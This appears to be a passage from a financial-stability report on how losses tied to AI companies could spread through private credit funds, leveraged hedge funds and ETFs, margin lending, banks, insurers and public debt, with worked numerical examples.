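Investors grew calmer before the loans improved. Withdrawal requests at Blue Owl's flagship semi-liquid fund fell again in the third quarter, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, and an analyst quoted by Kelly in November thought the situation was beginning to settle. A Bloomberg Intelligence survey found that demand for private credit was holding firm, though investors were more cautious (Randall, 2026, *Private credit demand holds firm, but investors are growing cautious*). In the second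 quarter, fundraising had been on course for a record year (Randall, 2026, *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*).

Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal found in August that bad loans at funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub had reached their highest level since at least 2021, according to *私募信贷风险暗涌* (龙, 2026). Bad loans made up 2.8% of loans at Blue Owl's funds. Ares, Golub and KKR had also lengthened their watch lists of borrowers showing signs of strain. Some funds marked down loans that were still paying interest, and even the better funds struggled to return 7% a year, compared with more than 10% in the past. One weak KKR fund lost 6.55% in the 12 months to June, after losing 9.17% the year before.

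Defaults on private credit nearly doubled in the third quarter, according to figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reported in December. Most of the increase came from broken covenants, not missed payments. A covenant is a condition in the loan contract, such as a limit on debt relative to profit, and a borrower can break one while still paying interest on time. These defaults are therefore better evidence of strain than of losses, and they give lenders a chance to demand changes early.

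Little of this damage came from AI. Healthcare companies had the most trouble in the August and December figures, and the problem loans in August also included businesses hurt by oil prices. It seems that private credit entered a weak period for ordinary reasons and that its largest suspected problem had yet to appear in the default data. Lenders had already become choosier, and Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, found that direct lending to software companies owned by private equity firms was declining, with a few exceptions.

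The possible losses are large for the funds' investors but modest for the financial system. If a quarter of software loans defaulted and lenders lost half of each, the losses on $500 billion of loans would be about $63 billion. The fund that lent $250 on $100 of investors' money would lose about $6, or most of a year's return. Banks that lend to private credit funds would lose money only after the funds' investors had lost theirs.

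### Will software companies adapt?

Many borrowers may benefit from AI. The IMF summarized the argument that customers stay with established software companies for reasons other than the difficulty of writing code, such as the companies' distribution networks, data, security and regulatory compliance, and the trouble of switching. A hospital is unlikely to replace its patient records system with one its staff built using an AI tool, because a mistake could harm patients and break the law. Software companies can also add AI to their own products and use it to reduce their programming costs. In the example, the company's profit would stay the same if its revenue and costs both fell by $10 million.

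Lenders say they consider AI risk when choosing borrowers. *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending* (Shperlik, 2026) reports that they rely on low loan-to-value ratios, borrowers with data that rivals can't copy, and tests of actual cash flow. Blue Owl's co-chief executive, Marc Lipschultz, said that software companies were among the firm's most profitable borrowers and that its watch list had hardly changed in a year, though he has an obvious interest in calming his investors. David Golub, who runs a competitor, was more guarded. He told analysts that the industry was in a credit cycle that was not especially bad but would have winners and losers.

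The weakness in the adaptation argument, as Avalos and colleagues pointed out, is that a company that adds AI to its product may keep its customers but earn less from each of them, because cheaper development also lets in more competitors. A shareholder in a strong software company may accept lower margins for a few years, but a lender whose loan was sized on revenue needs margins to rise. A low loan-to-value ratio protects the lender only if the company's valuation is right, and the valuation in the example depended on a buyer paying eight times revenue.

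### Do software loans offset data-center debt?

A fund that lends to both software companies and data centers is less hedged against AI's success or failure than it seems, because a lender gets back only what it lent plus interest, however well AI does. Shares in AI companies can rise enough to make up for losses on software loans, but data-center debt can't rise in the same way. In early 2026, when investors moved out of software shares and into companies that make AI hardware, someone who owned shares in both had some protection.

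Suppose a fund has $100 of each kind of loan, and that it would lose these amounts:

| | Data-center debt | Software loans | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds and computing power stays scarce | $0 | $15 | $15 |
| AI disappoints | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Interest rates jump | $20 | $15 | $35 |

The fund loses money in every case, but in the top two rows it loses on only half of its loans. If those two outcomes each have a 40% probability and the jump in rates has a 20% probability, the correlation between the two kinds of default is about −0.67. The fund then has a 20% chance of losing on all its loans at once, even though a risk manager might take the negative correlation as a sign of excellent diversification.

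Higher interest rates hurt both software companies and data-center developers because both rely on refinancing. Software companies mostly pay floating rates, so their interest bills rise quickly. A developer with fixed-rate bonds pays more only when it refinances them, though the bonds' market price drops at once. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that higher government bond yields could lower the prices of AI-related assets and of bonds that borrowers have pledged as collateral. Yoseloff blamed private credit's trouble on interest rates and high valuations as well as on software. *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse*, from Apollo, itself a large private lender, described AI disruption and persistently high rates as a double blow.

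Withdrawals can also link the two. Investors worried about software loans can only withdraw from the whole fund, and a manager who needs cash for withdrawals has less to lend to anyone, including data-center developers. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), another short BIS study, listed swings in private lenders' willingness to lend among the ways that shocks could reach AI projects. Direct-lending funds have also promised companies credit on demand, and Vamvakidis and Wu noted that borrowers are likely to use it when other money is scarce, just as the funds themselves run short of cash.

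Some managers run both kinds of investment. Blue Owl's funds own most of Meta's Louisiana venture, Apollo's funds lent money for the chips that SpaceX leases, and Blackstone invested in CoreWeave's $8.5 billion chip loan. All three limited withdrawals from private credit funds in 2026. Each fund is legally separate, so a loss on software loans in one doesn't reduce the assets of another. But the IMF found that withdrawal limits at one fund can damage confidence across the industry, and insurers and pension funds increasingly rely on the same managers. If these investors lost trust in a manager, they might reduce their investments in all of its funds.

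Prices in the fall of 2026 showed little sign that the two exposures offset each other. Software-loan yields had passed 13% by November 28, and yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, a leading data-center operator, had climbed steeply since June. General interest rates explain only a small part of either rise, because the average speculative-grade bond yielded less than 9% in October. Investors seem to have doubted software companies and CoreWeave at the same time, which would make sense if they expected AI to be both capable and cheap. However, one operator's bonds over a few months are weak evidence about the whole market.

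## How much borrowing is secured on AI shares?

Lenders to software companies and data centers expect repayment from a company's income, but lenders who take shares as collateral rely on the share price and can demand cash within days of a fall. Vamvakidis and Wu observed that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares, but nobody publishes a total. Hedge funds borrow from banks, and individuals borrow from their brokers. Some exchange-traded funds (ETFs) use borrowing to multiply each day's returns. Large shareholders also borrow against their stakes in single companies.

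### When a lender makes a margin call

Suppose an investor owns $100 of shares and borrows $50 against them, and the lender can make a margin call once the loan exceeds 70% of the shares' value. That happens when the shares are worth $50/0.7, or about $71, after a fall of about 29%. In general,

fall that triggers a call = 1 − (starting loan-to-value ratio / limit)

An investor who had borrowed $60 would get a margin call after a 14% fall, while one who had borrowed $25 would get one after a 64% fall.

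An investor who breaches the loan limit may have to sell far more shares than it takes to get back to that limit. If the shares fall to $70, the $50 loan is 71% of their value. The investor can get back to the 70% limit by selling $3.33 of shares and repaying that much of the loan. But if the contract requires a return to the original 50%, the investor has to sell $30 of shares, or 43% of the holding. The lender loses money only if the shares drop below $50 before anyone can sell them.

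### Hedge funds and their prime brokers

Hedge funds borrow mainly from prime brokers, the bank units that hold their shares as collateral and settle their trades. A fund can get the same exposure as buying shares with borrowed money through a derivative called a total return swap, in which the bank passes on a share's gains and losses and the fund puts up only a deposit.

The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that hedge funds' equity balances with prime brokers had reached a record after rising about 40% worldwide in a year. Its market contacts indicated that the funds' share positions had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors.

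Balances can grow this fast even if funds don't become more leveraged. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and $100 of debt, and its $200 of shares rise by 20% to $240. Its own capital is now $140, so it can borrow another $40 to buy more shares and still owe one dollar for each dollar of its own. Its debt has then grown by 40%. Constant leverage still poses a risk, because a fund that maintains it has to sell shares after prices fall.

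The IMF has the widest data on hedge funds, covering more than 25,000 of them in 78 countries. Their gross assets, which include those bought with borrowed money, grew from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026. Peck (2026), in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*, calculated that borrowing paid for $7.7 trillion of this. Investors' own money paid for the other $4.9 trillion, so the funds own on average about $2.60 of assets for each dollar of capital. These totals cover all the funds' assets, including government bonds, so they are of little use for estimating how much borrowing is secured on AI shares.

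The hedge funds' bets, including derivatives, had a total face value of $42.2 trillion, but many of those bets offset each other. The IMF called the funds "inherently opaque" and asked policymakers to close the gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds’ market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026). Each prime broker knows what a client owes it but may not know what that client owes other banks.

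IMF research found that in past periods of stress, the shares most exposed to positions crowded with hedge funds were about 10 percentage points more volatile than the least exposed. Their peak-to-trough falls were also four points deeper (Nordqvist, 2026, *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*). Hedge funds may prefer volatile shares, so crowding may not explain the whole difference. But the effects were stronger where crowding and borrowing occurred together, as one would expect if margin calls forced funds to sell.

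### The forced sale of July 2026

The hedge fund Situational Awareness, founded around 2024 by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, grew to well over $20 billion in about two years. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that the fund had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets on the AI supply chain. It owned shares in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and Nebius, which rents out AI computing power. Although these are different businesses in different countries, all four shares fell sharply within about a month as investors worried about the cost of AI investment and higher interest rates.

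The fund's lenders made margin calls, and Citadel, a larger investment firm, bought the part of the fund's stock portfolio that had been financed with borrowed money. Citadel paid less than the market price, according to Peck, and later closed the positions at a profit, according to Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026). The profit suggests that the shares were worth more to Citadel, which could wait to sell them, than to the fund, which had to sell immediately, though Citadel may also have traded well or been lucky.

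Christian Lundblad, a finance professor who took part in a discussion of the IMF's study, said that people who make excessive bets should sometimes lose money. That is a fair view of what happened to the fund's investors, but it is less reassuring for the wider market because the fund needed a buyer with enough spare cash to take most of its portfolio at once. In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading, according to Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026).

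### Leveraged exchange-traded funds

A leveraged ETF is designed to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return. For example, a 2x semiconductor fund should gain 4% on a day when semiconductor shares rise 2%. Its investors never get a margin call and can't lose more than they put in, but the fund has to trade every day to maintain that multiple.

Let a fund have assets A and a multiple L, so that it starts the day with exposure of L × A. If the index returns r, the exposure becomes L × A × (1 + r). The fund's assets become A × (1 + L × r), so for the next day it needs exposure of L × A × (1 + L × r). The difference is the amount it has to trade:

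trade = L(L − 1) × A × r

A 2x fund with $100 billion of assets has $200 billion of exposure. If the index falls by 5%, the fund loses $10 billion, leaving it with $90 billion of assets and $190 billion of exposure. Twice its assets is now $180 billion, so it has to sell $10 billion. The formula gives the same answer: 2 × 1 × $100 billion × −5% = −$10 billion.

| Fund with $100 billion of assets | L(L − 1) | Sales after a 5% fall |
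|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | $10 billion |
| 3x | 6 | $30 billion |
| −1x, which gains when the index falls | 2 | $10 billion |
| −2x | 6 | $30 billion |

Leveraged funds that bet against an index also sell after it falls. Their profits leave them with more assets, so they need a larger bet. Bullish and bearish leveraged funds therefore trade in the same direction.

Other traders can calculate the sales in advance, and some will have cash ready to buy, which can soften the effect. New investors can offset the sales entirely. If savers put $5 billion into the 2x fund after the fall, it has $95 billion of assets and needs $190 billion of exposure, which it already has. Withdrawals of $5 billion would instead double the fund's sales to $20 billion.

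In July 2026 the Bank of England estimated the size of US leveraged equity ETFs at around $200 billion, compared with around $15 trillion for ordinary ones. If the leveraged funds all had a multiple of 2, a 5% fall in the market would make them sell $20 billion of shares. With a multiple of 3, they would sell $60 billion. Investors trade hundreds of billions of dollars of US shares on an ordinary day, so the whole market could absorb these sales much more easily than the market for a handful of chip makers' shares could.

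Much of the money was in chip makers. Leveraged semiconductor ETFs in the US nearly tripled in size between late March and their peak in June, then lost $63 billion, leaving $100 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *美国杠杆半导体ETF资产规模从峰值暴跌630亿美元*. That would put the peak at $163 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a total of $200 billion for all leveraged equity ETFs. Wallstreetcn may have counted exposure instead of assets. If so, 2x funds with $100 billion of exposure would have $50 billion of assets and would sell $5 billion after a 5% fall.

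Wallstreetcn described the drop of around 39% in these funds' assets as large-scale deleveraging, but falling share prices alone could explain it. A 2x fund loses about that much if chip shares fall by roughly 20%, even if investors withdraw nothing.

Options can cause similar selling. A bank that sells a put option, which lets the buyer sell shares at a fixed price, loses money as the shares fall. It can protect itself by selling shares, and it needs to sell more as the price drops further. In April 2026 the IMF warned that option sellers and leveraged ETFs could speed up a fall, and noted that both markets had grown much larger in recent years.

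### Margin accounts

Individuals can borrow from their brokers through margin accounts. US rules generally let them borrow half the price of a share and require their own stake to stay above 25% of the shares' value, so someone who borrows the maximum gets a margin call if the shares fall by a third. Many brokers set stricter limits.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in its *Margin Statistics* the total that customers owe on margin accounts at the end of each month. Customers owed a record $1.5 trillion in June 2026 and $1.48 trillion in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026). The June balance was 22% higher than the $1.23 trillion owed in December 2025, while the S&P 500 gained around 10% over roughly the same period, so rising share prices alone don't explain the increase.

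The Federal Reserve's *Security Brokers and Dealers; Receivables Due from Customers* puts customers' debts to brokers, including loans, at $610 billion at the end of 2025, half of FINRA's figure for the same date. FINRA's total covers all customers with margin accounts, both professionals and households, so adding it to prime brokerage balances would count some loans twice.

FINRA publishes only totals, not which shares the borrowers own. If margin accounts held the same mix as the S&P 500, about half of the $1.48 trillion, or $740 billion, would be secured on shares in AI companies. The true figure could be higher, because people who borrow to buy shares may prefer the ones that have been rising fastest.

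Margin debt seems useful for judging how vulnerable a market is but much less useful for timing a fall, as Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* (2026) argued. Some analysts treat it as a warning of a crash. Its annual growth slowed from 53.7% in May to 31.4% in September, and Paul Ciana, a strategist at Bank of America, said that earlier market peaks had also come with slower borrowing after extreme growth. But rising share prices give investors more collateral to borrow against, so debt and prices would tend to peak together even if neither caused the other.

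### Loans against large stakes

Founders and investment companies often borrow against shares because selling them would mean paying tax or giving up control. In late 2025, SoftBank could borrow up to $20 billion against its shares in Arm, a British chip designer, and had borrowed $8.5 billion. It has also sought loans against its stake in OpenAI.

A lender that seized a large block of SoftBank's Arm shares would struggle to sell them. SoftBank owns nearly 90% of Arm, so only about a tenth of the company trades on the market, and selling billions of dollars of shares would push the price down. SoftBank's investments in Arm and OpenAI could also lose value at the same time. Suppose a company borrows $20 against $100 of shares in a chip designer and invests the money in an AI lab. If both investments lose half their value, the company's assets fall from $120 to $60. After subtracting the debt,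 its net worth falls from $100 to $40, a loss of 60%.

Oracle reported in 2025 that its co-founder Larry Ellison had pledged 346 million shares, roughly 30% of his holding, as collateral for personal debts. US companies have to disclose how many shares their directors and top executives have pledged, but not how much those people have borrowed. Some companies limit this borrowing. Tesla, for example, caps Elon Musk's loans at 25% of the value of the shares he pledges, or $3.5 billion if that is lower. If a lender made a margin call when the loan reached 70% of the shares' value, shares pledged at Tesla's 25% limit would have to fall by 64% to trigger one.

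Employees of AI labs may borrow to exercise their options or pay the resulting tax. Nobody publishes a total for these loans, or for loans to smaller founders and early investors.

### Why unlisted shares make poor collateral

Unlisted shares have no daily price, so a lender may find out too late that its collateral has lost value. Suppose it lends $50 against shares in an AI lab that were worth $100 at the last funding round. Over the next year, the lab's prospects worsen and the shares' true value falls to $40, but the lab doesn't raise money, so the recorded value stays at $100. If the next funding round sets the price at $40, the loan exceeds the value of its collateral by $10. With listed shares, the lender would have made a margin call when their value fell to $71.

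Selling the shares is also difficult. The company may have the right to block a sale or to buy the shares first, and the few possible buyers will want information that the lender may not have. If the lab is in trouble, other holders will probably be trying to sell too. The lender can't protect itself by betting against the shares either. Lenders who accept such collateral therefore tend to lend a smaller part of its value, charge more, or insist that the borrower repay from other assets if the shares don't cover the loan.

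A stock market listing solves only some of these problems immediately. Anthropic's shares have had a daily price since November 2026, which makes them better collateral. But the company sold only about a 5% stake, and insiders usually can't sell for months after an IPO, so a lender to an insider might see the price fall long before it could sell the shares.

### How falling prices and tighter lending reinforce each other

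The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen explained how margin calls can turn a modest fall into a large one in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). In their model, lenders require traders to cover a fraction m of each position with their own capital, so traders with capital W can hold at most

largest position = W / m

When prices fall, the traders' capital, W, shrinks and they have to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen called this the loss spiral, because the sales cause further losses. In the margin spiral, lenders see prices swinging and raise the margin requirement, m, which forces more sales. Those sales make prices swing more, and lenders raise m again.

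Suppose funds own $200 billion of chip shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, and their lenders require m = 50%. Bad news cuts prices by 10%. The shares are then worth $180 billion and the funds' capital is $80 billion, which supports only $160 billion of shares, so they have to sell $20 billion. If every $10 billion of sales lowers prices by another 1%, the spiral soon fades. The funds sell about $24 billion in total, and prices end up 12% lower instead of 10%.

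If lenders respond to the first fall by raising the margin requirement, m, to 60%, the same $80 billion of capital supports only $133 billion of shares. The funds have to sell about $51 billion in total, more than twice as much as if m had not changed, and prices end up almost 15% lower.

If prices fell only because traders needed cash, the shares would be cheap and therefore safer collateral, and lenders who knew the shares' true value could lower m. Lenders raise m when they can't tell whether prices fell because of a rush of sellers or because of bad news about the companies. This is especially hard to judge for AI shares because so much of their value depends on profits in the 2030s and beyond.

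Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model also explains why trouble can appear suddenly. Traders with plenty of capital can absorb small shocks by buying when others need to sell. Once they reach their limit, even a small loss forces them to sell too.

### Are these positions too small to matter?

The borrowing is small compared with the whole market. Leveraged equity ETFs are about 1.3% of the size of ordinary ones. Wealth in America, a website that compiles official statistics, puts margin debt at 1.13% of the value of US shares in 2025, but that implies a market worth about $108 trillion, which probably includes unlisted companies. Listed US shares were worth nearer $70 trillion, which would make the ratio about 1.8%. The IMF estimates that crowding made falls four percentage points deeper, which is also modest next to the 40% fall in AI shares considered earlier.

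These comparisons probably understate the risk in individual shares, because most shareholders don't trade on any given day. The price depends on how much the forced sellers have to sell and how much other investors are ready to buy. In the chip example, suppose the funds had owned $1 trillion of shares instead of $200 billion, with everything else the same, including m = 50%. After the initial 10% fall, their first sale would be $100 billion, which would lower prices by another 10% and force a second sale of $80 billion. In the end they would sell about $283 billion, and prices would fall by 33% in total, compared with 12% when the funds owned $200 billion.

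The result depends heavily on the assumption that each $10 billion of sales lowers prices by 1%. Nobody knows the true figure for a panic, and it would certainly vary between companies. Nvidia's shares trade in enormous volumes, while Situational Awareness owned shares in several much smaller companies.

Hedge funds also bet against shares and have to buy them back to close those bets, which adds buyers when prices fall. Some have plenty of cash, as Citadel did in July. In November, after more selling that autumn, the Bank of England still considered hedge fund leverage high by historical standards. If AI shares fell far enough for prime brokers to raise margin requirements for all their clients, the funds best placed to buy cheap shares would have less money to buy them.

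## How could losses on AI spread to banks, insurers and governments?

An AI correction would first hurt shareholders, hedge funds and private credit investors, most of whom chose to take the risk. It would do wider harm if it weakened the banks, insurers and governments that everyone else relies on. The ECB judged in November 2026 that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their close links with nonbanks.

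### Bank loans to nonbanks

If a bank lends to a private credit fund that lends to software companies, the bank depends on those companies' customers. In October 2025 the IMF estimated that US and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to nonbanks. Loans made up $2.6 trillion of this, and the rest was promised credit that the nonbanks had not yet used.

US banks' loans to nonbanks grew by 21.9% a year from 2010 to 2024, a 16-fold increase, according to ICBA's *FDIC* (2026), a community bankers' summary of research by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. These figures exclude unused credit lines. In 2026, US banks' loans to nonbanks grew by 18% and their exposure to private equity and private credit grew by 30%, according to the IMF's October report, as cited in World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026).

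Most bank lending to nonbanks has little to do with AI. The FDIC's category includes insurers and mortgage lenders, and only about a quarter of the money goes to private equity funds, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Finds Steep Rise in Loans From Banks to Nonbanks* (2026). The IMF put US banks' exposure to private equity and private credit funds at $497 billion in mid-2025, including unused credit. If that exposure grew by 30%, it would reach about $650 billion. If a fifth of that depended on software companies, as a fifth of private credit does, banks' exposure to software companies through these funds would be about $130 billion.

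US banks could absorb a large loss on that sum. They earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (FDIC, 2026). The funds' own capital would also absorb losses first. If a fund has borrowed $150 from a bank to make $250 of loans, the loans must lose 40% of their value before the bank loses anything.

Bank rules take account of this protection. Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight to work out how much capital the bank needs. A bank that lends $100 to an ordinary company usually has to count the full $100, but it may count only $20 if it lends to a fund with good collateral. At a capital ratio of 13%, it needs $13 of capital for the first loan and $2.60 for the second. Banks therefore have a reason to lend to funds instead of companies, which makes them depend more on the funds' collateral being worth what the funds say it is.

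Banks' exposure to nonbanks is also uneven. In the IMF article *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks*, Adrian (2025) noted that many US and euro area banks have nonbank exposures larger than their Tier 1 capital, the money that absorbs losses while a bank stays in business. In the United States, such banks held almost half of the assets in the IMF's sample. They relied more than other banks on wholesale funding, which comes from professional investors who tend to withdraw faster than ordinary depositors. Five large fund managers accounted for about a third of all loan commitments to private equity and private credit, so trouble at one manager could reach many banks.

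In October 2026 the IMF wrote that US banks' exposures to nonbanks "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own" but could cause meaningful losses under severe stress. The figures above support that view. Software loans alone look too small to threaten the largest banks, though a smaller bank with a few bad funds among its clients could get into trouble.

### Credit lines that everyone uses at once

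When other money is scarce, companies tend to draw on their credit lines, which let them borrow on demand up to a limit. Suppose a software company draws $10 million from its private credit fund. The fund keeps little cash, so it draws $10 million from its bank. The bank has to find the money while many of its other clients are also borrowing, and its own lenders may be getting nervous.

Drawing on a credit line can weaken a bank even if every borrower eventually repays. Suppose a bank has $13 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 13%. It has lent $20 to private credit funds at a 20% risk weight, which accounts for $4 of its risk-weighted assets, and has promised them another $15. For simplicity, assume the unused promise requires no capital.

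In a downturn, the funds draw the $15 and their collateral weakens, so the risk weight rises to 50%. The $35 of loans now counts as $17.50. The bank's risk-weighted assets rise to $113.50 and its ratio falls to about 11.5%, although it has lost no money. To get back to 13%, it could raise new capital or lend $13.50 less to ordinary businesses. Software companies' worries about their own credit might therefore reduce lending to unrelated businesses, such as a bakery.

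The IMF tested how US and euro area banks would cope if nonbanks drew every unused credit line and the average risk weight rose from 20% to 50%. Capital ratios fell by more than one percentage point at about 10% of US banks and 30% of European ones. About 4% of US banks, with less than 1% of the assets, would not have had enough liquid assets to pay out the money. The share of banks falling short rose to 14% if they could use only their cash and deposits at other banks.

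These are extreme assumptions, because some borrowers would not need their credit lines. Much of the money would return to the banking system, since companies that draw cash as a precaution usually deposit it. But they may deposit it at a different bank, so the lender could still run short of cash.

### Insurers and pension funds

Life insurers collect premiums and owe payments decades later. They can wait years for a loan to be repaid, so private credit and long-term data-center bonds suit them. But if the borrower defaults, the insurer still owes its customers the same amount, and its capital must absorb the loss.

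Suppose an insurer has $100 of assets and owes its customers $92, which leaves $8 of capital. Of its assets, $15 is in software loans and data-center debt. If these lose a fifth of their value, the insurer loses $3, or more than a third of its capital. It can probably still pay its customers, but it may stop buying corporate debt until it has rebuilt its capital, which would make it harder for other companies to borrow.

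When a pension fund loses money, the employer usually has to make up any shortfall if the scheme is defined benefit, meaning that it guarantees a pension. In a defined contribution scheme, savers bear the loss through smaller pensions.

Pension funds and insurers can also run short of cash while still solvent. Many use derivatives that gain when interest rates fall, because their future payments become more expensive to fund at low rates. When rates rise, the funds have to hand over cash to cover losses on the derivatives. A fund with $30 in private loans, $60 in bonds and shares and $10 in cash might face a demand for $15. It can't sell the private loans quickly at a fair price, so it pays the $10 in cash and sells $5 of bonds to cover the rest. If many funds do this together, they push bond prices down and interest rates up, which leads to further demands for cash.

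An AI correction wouldn't necessarily trigger this. Investors often buy government bonds when shares crash, which lowers interest rates, and the same derivatives would then bring the funds cash. The funds are in most danger if AI assets and government bonds fall together.

There is little evidence that these holdings are big enough to matter. Vamvakidis and Wu reported that pension funds and insurers had put more money into illiquid assets and derivatives, but did not give amounts. Euro area investors are also directly exposed through the euro bonds that companies issue to pay for AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

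Hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, so an insurer invested in a fund that tracked that market would have had little exposure to them through it. That share is rising, and an insurer may own far more AI-related debt through private deals. The Bank of England warned in July that financial firms may struggle to know their full exposure, because AI companies use many kinds of finance and some of the arrangements are opaque.

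### Forced sales of assets unrelated to AI

When a hedge fund sells other assets to make up for a loss on AI shares, the sale can be several times as large as the loss.

Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, made up of $25 of its own capital and $75 of debt. It loses $5 on AI shares. It now has $95 of assets and $20 of capital, so its assets are 4.75 times its capital instead of 4 times. To return to its old ratio it can own only $80 of assets, so it sells $15 of other holdings and repays $15 of debt. In general,

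sale = (assets / capital − 1) × loss

After a $5 loss, a fund that keeps its assets at twice its capital would have to sell $5 of assets, while a fund that keeps them at ten times its capital would have to sell $45.

The fund's sale can hurt people who own no AI assets. A group of such funds with $100 billion of assets in total might lose $5 billion on AI shares and sell $15 billion of corporate bonds. If every $10 billion of sales lowers the price of those bonds by 0.5%, the price would fall by 0.75%. Other investors who own $500 billion of the bonds would then lose $3.75 billion, three-quarters as much as the funds lost on AI.

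The economists Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar generalized this in *Vulnerable Banks* (2015). In their model, each bank that takes a loss sells assets to return to its target leverage. The sales lower prices, so every other bank that owns those assets also takes a loss. A bank does more harm to others if it is large, has borrowed a lot, is hit hard by the original shock, or sells assets that other banks own in large amounts. The economists applied the model to European banks' holdings of government debt in 2010 and 2011. The same steps apply to hedge funds.

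The model assumes that banks sell a little of everything they own and that prices respond in a fixed way. Real sellers choose what to sell, and prices may hardly move if they sell government bonds, which trade in a huge market, but may fall a lot if they sell the bonds of small companies.

However, some hedge funds buy US government bonds with borrowed money. In a basis trade, they also sell futures contracts on the bonds, to profit from a small gap between the two prices. The IMF put these trades at roughly $1 trillion. A fund that also bets on AI shares might have to cut its basis trade and sell bonds after losing money on the shares. Dealers, the firms that buy bonds from sellers and hold them until other buyers appear, could struggle to handle many such sales at once.

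Ordinary bond funds would add to the sales if savers withdrew money. US bond funds manage about $5 trillion, almost a quarter of it in US government bonds. The IMF estimated that withdrawals like those of April 2025, combined with a 0.6 percentage point rise in interest rates, would force the funds to sell $66 billion of assets, more than half of it government bonds. In its most severe case, the funds would sell more government bonds than dealers held at the time.

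After the war in the Middle East began in early 2026, hedge funds cut their positions and worsened swings in UK government bond prices, but the Bank of England found that the market absorbed the sales. This is only mildly reassuring about a fall in AI shares, because the 2026 shock came from energy prices and the funds had not just lost heavily on shares.

### Falling household wealth and AI investment

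An AI correction could cause a recession that hurts even banks with no link to nonbanks or AI. People whose savings have shrunk spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Businesses then lose sales and cut jobs, and more borrowers miss their payments.

Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy over $20 trillion of American households' wealth, about 70% of a year's US output. That loss would cut consumption growth by about 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by about 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion.

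Americans spend about $20 trillion a year, so a 3.5% cut is about $700 billion. Gopinath's estimate therefore implies that households spend about 3.5 cents less for every dollar of wealth they lose. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek found a similar effect, 3.2 cents a year, in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) by comparing US counties where people owned many shares with counties where they owned few.

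The S&P 500 rose about 10% between December 2025 and late June 2026, so by then the same percentage fall would have cost households more, roughly $22 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 3.5 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $770 billion a year less.

A crash confined to AI companies would do less damage. In the earlier example, only AI shares lose value and the S&P 500 falls 20%. Gopinath's $35 trillion is about half the value of all listed US shares, so that fall might cost about $14 trillion, of which US households would bear about $8 trillion. They would spend about $280 billion less, a little under 1% of US output. That would slow the economy noticeably but probably wouldn't cause a severe recession without other shocks.

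The wealth effect might also be weaker than these estimates. Rich households own most shares, and they can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. A brief crash would matter less than a lasting one, because people don't usually change their budgets after one bad month. But the estimates leave out the damage from more expensive credit. When the Bank of England modeled a global AI correction, higher borrowing costs for companies reduced UK output more than lower share prices did.

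Falling AI investment would also reduce demand. If companies halved this investment, which was around 1% of US output in January 2026, they would directly cut US demand by up to 0.5% of output. The United States imports many of the chips and servers, so some of the loss would fall on East Asian exporters instead. Hyperscalers' existing contracts would slow the fall in investment.

Central banks usually respond to a slump by cutting interest rates, but they may have less freedom to do so this time. According to the ECB, higher energy prices had pushed up inflation by November 2026, and major central banks were raising rates. UK households and companies would at least enter a downturn with total debt that the Bank of England considered low by historical standards.

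### Government debt

Governments depend on AI because growth makes debt easier to carry. A government's debt ratio, its debt divided by the country's yearly output, changes each year by roughly

change = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

If growth exceeds the interest rate, a government can run a small primary deficit forever without its debt rising relative to GDP. The primary deficit is spending other than interest, minus revenue. Growth here includes inflation, and the interest rate is the average on all the government's debt.

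The Bank of England reported in July that investors expected AI-driven growth to help governments carry their debts. Suppose a government owes 100% of output:

| | Interest rate | Growth | Primary deficit | Yearly change in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI growth arrives | 4% | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| Growth disappoints | 4% | 3% | 2% | +3 points |
| Growth disappoints and interest rates fall | 3% | 3% | 2% | +2 points |
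| Growth disappoints and lenders lose confidence | 5% | 3% | 2% | +4 points |

The deficit is larger in the last three rows because companies and shareholders who earn less pay less tax, and governments have to support more unemployed people. At three points a year, the debt ratio would reach about 130% in ten years. Investors who foresaw this might demand higher interest immediately, which would make the problem worse.

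The AI boom can also make government borrowing more expensive, because hyperscalers and governments compete for the same savings. If saving doesn't increase, large and sustained AI investment raises real (after-inflation) interest rates. A collapse of the boom would remove this pressure, so it might lower the interest rates governments pay while also reducing their tax revenue.

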